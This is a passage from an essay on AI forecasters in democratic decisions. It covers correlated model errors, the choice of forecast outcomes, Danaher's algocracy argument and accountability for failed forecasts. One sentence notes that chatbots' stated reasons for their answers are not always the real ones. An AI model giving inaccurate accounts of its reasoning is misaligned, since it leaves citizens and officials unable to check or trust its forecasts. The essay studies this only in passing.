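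The share of voters who copy an AI is probably still below the tipping point in the example, since only 7% of respondents in the Scottish survey had even asked a chatbot for help deciding how to vote. But the tipping point falls from 9% to 2% if the other voters are right 51% of the time instead of 55%.

### Whether several AI systems count as several advisers

Using different chatbots would protect voters if the chatbots made different mistakes. Suppose the 200 copiers in the 55% case split evenly among three advisers, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others. The majority is then right about 96% of the time, compared with 80% if they all copy one adviser. All three advisers are wrong at once less than 1% of the time.

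Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested how far the errors of real models coincide. He put 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model saw the question and some background and returned a single probability. Its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Averaged across pairs of models, the correlation between errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

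A standard formula converts this into an effective number of advisers. For k equally good advisers whose errors have a correlation of r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18.

Averaging the three models therefore reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives approximately 1.3). On this measure, consulting all three gives a citizen little more accuracy than consulting one.

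The correlation probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose two perfectly calibrated forecasters have separate clues about events that happen half the time. Each clue points the right way 75% of the time, so each forecaster answers either 75% or 25%. Both errors are negative when an event happens, because neither forecaster said 100%, and positive when it doesn't, because neither said 0%. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.75, although they share no evidence. Spiro contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but he took those figures from earlier research and did not measure individual people on the same questions.

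All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared mistake, because calibrated forecasters would have no such bias. If citizens ask whether a policy *will* achieve something, models with this bias will tend to make the policy look more promising than it is, and switching to another company's model won't reveal the problem.

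The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions because all three models had given extreme forecasts that turned out right, but excluding those questions barely changed the correlation (0.78). The models are also old by 2026 standards and had no search tools. Today's systems might agree less if they gather different evidence, or more if they find the same articles.

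Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the community's forecast before the launch with its forecast at least two months afterwards. The forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. Once Spiro allowed for that, he could detect no influence from the models.

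This is weak evidence that people are resisting the models' errors. If the real effect was as large as Spiro's estimate, his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Spiro also measured the models' influence using systems that didn't exist in early 2023, so a forecaster who copied the original ChatGPT might not have moved towards those later systems' forecasts.

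Some of the overlap between people's errors and the models' may predate ChatGPT. Spiro compared average errors in five subjects, such as health and technology, and found that people's errors before ChatGPT followed nearly the same pattern as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Five subjects are too few for a firm conclusion, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. But if models learn their biases from what people write, an AI adviser is least likely to correct people on the questions where they most need correcting.

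### Who chooses what to forecast

The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct. A forecast that traffic will fall by a tenth is either correct or incorrect, but the question of whether the city should adopt the charge may have no answer that suits both the nurse who would pay £2,200 a year and the pensioner who would pay nothing. Miller (1994) considers the variant of the theorem that allows for conflicting interests and regards that variant as more relevant to politics.

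Even if a resident asks only for the facts, somebody has to choose which consequences to forecast. This affects the third premise of the argument for deferring, that the question is factual.

Suppose an AI forecaster gives the following probabilities for 2028. The figures are invented, but assume that they are perfectly calibrated and that the futures with and without the charge are otherwise alike, so any difference in probability between the two is an effect of the charge.

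| List | Outcome in 2028 | With the charge | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Traffic entering the centre has fallen by at least a tenth | 55% | 15% |
| A | Buses cross the centre at least three minutes faster | 60% | 10% |
| A | Air in the centre meets the legal limit for nitrogen dioxide | 70% | 45% |
| B | More than 30 shops in the centre have closed | 50% | 30% |
| B | Traffic has risen by a tenth on the estates just outside the zone | 45% | 10% |
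| B | At least 1,000 low-paid workers spend over a tenth of their pay on driving to work | 80% | 5% |

A resident who sees only list A will probably support the charge, and one who sees only list B will probably oppose it. Neither has received a false or biased forecast, and both may believe they made the value judgement themselves. A forecaster's track record would not reveal the influence of the choice of list, because the forecaster could score equally well on both.

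The time span a forecast covers can tilt it in the same way. Shops might close in the first year, while cleaner air might take fifteen years to show its benefits for children's lungs. A forecast that stops in 2028 includes the harm and leaves out most of the benefit. One for 2040 might capture the benefit but miss the harm, since the closed shops would have new tenants by then. AI forecasters have track records mainly on short-range questions, so a council that used only well-tested forecasts would give too little weight to the slowest effects.

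Averages can also hide who is affected. In a city of 100,000 people, the charge might save 95,000 of them time worth £100 a year each and cost the other 5,000 a net £1,500 each. The total gain is £9.5 million and the total loss is £7.5 million, so it is true that "the average resident gains £20", but someone who saw only that average would not know that one resident in twenty loses £1,500.

Parties, newspapers and campaigners have always chosen which consequences of a policy to talk about, and they choose them to win. An AI forecaster's list of consequences could well be fairer. But a voter knows that a party leaflet is one-sided, and the other party will send her its own. She has less reason to look for omissions in an AI's answer that seems complete, and a popular chatbot could give much the same list to millions of people.

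Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told a conference that he wants forecasters to start from questions policymakers care about instead of from the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). That would make forecasts more useful to governments. But if policymakers supplied all the questions, the forecasts would cover only the consequences officials already had in mind, and forecasters might never ask the questions that residents of the estates outside the zone want answered.

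A council could reduce this problem by asking both supporters and opponents of a policy which outcomes to forecast, fixing the list before anyone runs a forecast, and publishing all the results. Neither side could then drop an outcome after seeing an unfavorable forecast. A citizen working alone can ask the AI which outcomes the policy's strongest supporters and opponents would each want to know about, and have it forecast those too. She would still have to decide how much each outcome matters, because a forecast can't do that for her.

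The third premise therefore holds for individual well-defined forecasts, but not for a summary of "what the policy would do", even if every number in the summary is sound.

### Rule by the better informed

If an AI forecaster did judge policies better than the public, someone might ask why the public should decide at all. Philosophers have discussed the same question about human experts under the name *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know more. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sets out the argument for it in a form he takes from Estlund:

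1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them.
2. Some people are better than others at knowing which outcomes these are.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them.
4. So authority should rest with those who know more.

A decision is legitimate, in this sense, if the government has the right to impose it on people. Estlund states the argument in order to resist it. He accepts that some people judge politics better than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In his view, those who lose their say are owed a justification they can understand and accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks nobody can identify the more competent citizens beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object. A university degree, for example, might be a poor guide to political judgement.

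The part of his objection about identifying competence is weaker against AI forecasters than against graduates, at least for event forecasts. A public record on thousands of questions is much better evidence of competence than a degree, and a sceptic can inspect it. No comparable record exists for causal forecasts, and none could exist for the choice of outcomes. A good Brier score shows skill at forecasting events, so it wouldn't justify a government in handing policy to an AI.

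Danaher extends the worry from experts to computer programs. He uses *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so shape and limit how people can take part in them. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part and understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even if the algorithms work well and nobody has misused any data.

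Danaher fears that public decisions could become like Amazon's warehouses, where workers know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. People used to store books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone could find their way around. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space. This is more efficient, but workers can't find anything unless the software gives them a route. Public decisions could change in the same way one useful step at a time, without anyone choosing the final result.

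He thinks people must be able to examine and dispute the factors behind a decision that the state will force on them, so a general explanation such as "the system picks out likely tax evaders" would not satisfy him. This is difficult because companies and governments keep their programs secret, people often can't tell why a program that learns from data gave a particular answer, and each program depends on many others.

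Danaher does not conclude that governments should do without algorithms. They can find tax evasion that overworked officials would miss, and careful designers may be able to make them less biased than the people they replace. He cares about both good results and fair procedures because either standard alone could justify something terrible. If only results mattered, treating witnesses cruelly could be justified when it produced more accurate verdicts. A respectful process that reliably ended in disaster could be justified if only procedure mattered.

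### How far the objection reaches AI forecasts

A resident who asks an AI forecaster about the charge and then votes is still taking part in the decision, because she can ignore the answer. Danaher's argument applies much more strongly inside government. If a ministry ran a thousand possible policies through a forecaster and sent ministers the ten with the best scores, the public would debate ten options without knowing why the other 990 were dropped. The argument would apply most strongly to a law that automatically released money or closed a service when a forecast crossed a threshold.

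But the voting example shows that the concern isn't limited to governments. When 200 of 1,001 residents copied the adviser, its advice decided practically every vote, even though everyone kept the right to vote and no one had agreed to let it rule. The public would have something close to rule by the better informed without having chosen it.

Citizens already defer to experts they can't check. Hardly anyone who votes on a pension reform understands the actuaries' models. Danaher agrees that this happens, but calls it a compromise that people should overcome if they can. He also worries that data-mining will widen the gap between those who control data-mining systems and everyone else. His standard may be too demanding, because a state that could act only on reasoning every citizen could examine in detail could hardly regulate medicines or build bridges.

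The comparison with experts also leaves out some differences. A parliamentary committee can summon an actuary, ask her why she assumed 2% growth, and hear a second actuary disagree. Experts come from different schools and employers, while a few companies supply most of the models behind AI forecasters. But reasons have become easier to get since Danaher wrote, because chatbots can now discuss their answers in ordinary language, though the reasons they give are not always the real ones.

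Danaher considered giving every citizen an AI assistant to help her understand other AI systems, but he doubted that this would restore control. In chess, teams of a person and a computer once played better than either alone, but the best chess players were not the best team members because they tended to overrule the computer too often. The successful team members deferred to it. Danaher concluded that personal assistants might turn citizens into recipients of machine advice even faster. His objection is a good one if the citizen wants only the most accurate forecast. But she can also use the assistant to find out which assumption the government's figure depends on most, and then argue about that assumption at a public meeting.

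Another reply is that accurate forecasts can strengthen democratic control by exposing bad policies. A minister's claim that a rent cap will produce more housing is harder to challenge when only the ministry can afford to model it. If any tenant, landlord or journalist can get a good forecast within minutes, the minister has to explain why her forecast differs from theirs. This would widen participation, contrary to Danaher's second premise.

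In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander is not sure that exposure to AI advice would be enough to change minds. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he asks why one more expert would make a difference just because it is a machine. He also sees well-informed people repeat claims every day that a chatbot would immediately correct. In his more hopeful scenario, a run of good judgments by AI might gradually restore the public's habit of listening to experts, who lost its trust after some bad judgments in the late 2010s and early 2020s. The same history suggests that a few prominent failures could quickly reverse that progress.

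### Giving reasons in public debate

People can answer a reason more easily than a number. If a councillor says that a congestion charge will cut traffic because it did so in three similar cities, an opponent can reply that those cities had trams. If he says only that an AI gives the charge a 55% chance of cutting traffic, she can reply that her AI gives 35%, and neither has explained to the audience how the charge would affect traffic.

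Debate also works by bringing together what different people know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group whose members have the same information and think alike gains little from deliberating, because they have nothing to teach one another. If forty residents read the same AI answer before a public meeting, they may arrive with the same five facts. A bus driver who knows that a bridge on the diversion route is too low for double-deckers might not mention it, assuming the forecast already accounts for it.

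An AI forecaster could also make the meeting better informed. It can search hundreds of sources and tell residents how such charges worked abroad, which few of them would otherwise have heard. Much depends on whether the chair collects what residents know before showing them the forecast. If so, the bus driver speaks up, and residents can test the forecast like any other contribution, by adding the low bridge to the question, running the forecast again and showing everyone how far the answer moves.

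The council also owes the losing side its reasons. A shopkeeper whose business fails after the charge comes in might accept that the council weighed the risk to shops against cleaner air and chose cleaner air. He can still disagree with that choice and campaign to reverse it. If the council says only that the forecast favoured the charge, it gives him no reasons to dispute and hides the fact that somebody judged his losses to be worth bearing.

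### Who answers when a forecast fails

Suppose the council adopts the charge because an AI forecast a 55% chance that traffic would fall, and traffic doesn't fall. The councillors can say they relied on the forecast, and the AI's developer can reply that it implied a 45% chance of failure. Both have a fair point, so voters have nobody to hold responsible.

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, wants to prevent this gap. At the conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School, she welcomed the use of predictions up to the point of decision, but insisted on "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before officials act on them. She compared this to autonomous weapons. In her view, however good the forecast, a person should decide whether to order an evacuation or send in troops, and should be accountable for the decision.

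Officials can formally meet her demand by signing whatever the system recommends, and Danaher explains why they often would. If they can't follow how an algorithm reached its result, they are in no position to challenge it, and if they rely on specialists to explain it, the specialists gain the power that the algorithm seemed to have. Voters then know which official to blame, but that official has no real control over the decision.

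However, the official can exercise real judgement without understanding how a language model works. She needs to know which outcomes the forecast covered, what assumptions it relied on and how the system has done on similar questions. She should also be able to say what probability would have changed her decision. If she would have approved the charge at 20% as readily as at 55%, the forecast didn't affect her decision, and voters should judge her on her other reasons.

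Danaher describes a legal proposal by Crawford and Schultz for people an algorithm has singled out, for example as bad credit risks. They would be told that an algorithm was involved, could see and dispute the evidence, and could appeal to an impartial judge. A council could offer the public something similar for policy forecasts. Before the vote, it would publish the exact questions put to the system, the probabilities it gave, its version, and the name of the official who chose to rely on it. Residents could challenge the questions, and an independent body could rerun them.

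Publishing forecasts in advance could make officials more accountable. Philip Tetlock told the same conference that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Well-known experts have little to gain from giving a number, because they risk their status if it turns out wrong. A council that publishes numbers can't avoid scrutiny as easily, because people can compare its forecasts with the results. If it approved 20 unrelated schemes, each with a well-calibrated 55% forecast of success, about 11 should succeed, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would be less than 1%.

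Kayyem judges disaster management by the harm avoided, so 4,000 deaths, though terrible, may be a success if 100,000 people would otherwise have died. Voters can give officials credit for that only if they have a believable forecast, made in advance, of what would have happened without the officials' actions. Judging officials this way also gives them a reason to prefer gloomy forecasts. If an agency publishes a forecast of 100,000 deaths when 10,000 is more realistic, and 4,000 people die, it appears to have saved 96,000 lives instead of 6,000. Somebody other than the agency should therefore commission the forecast.

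In some emergencies, such as when a flood barrier may have to close within minutes, officials don't have time to consider each forecast. They can still take responsibility beforehand by setting the probability of flooding at which the barrier closes, publishing it and explaining how they weighed the harm from flooding against the harm from blocking the harbour. If the barrier closes and no flood comes, residents then know who set the threshold and can argue for a different one.
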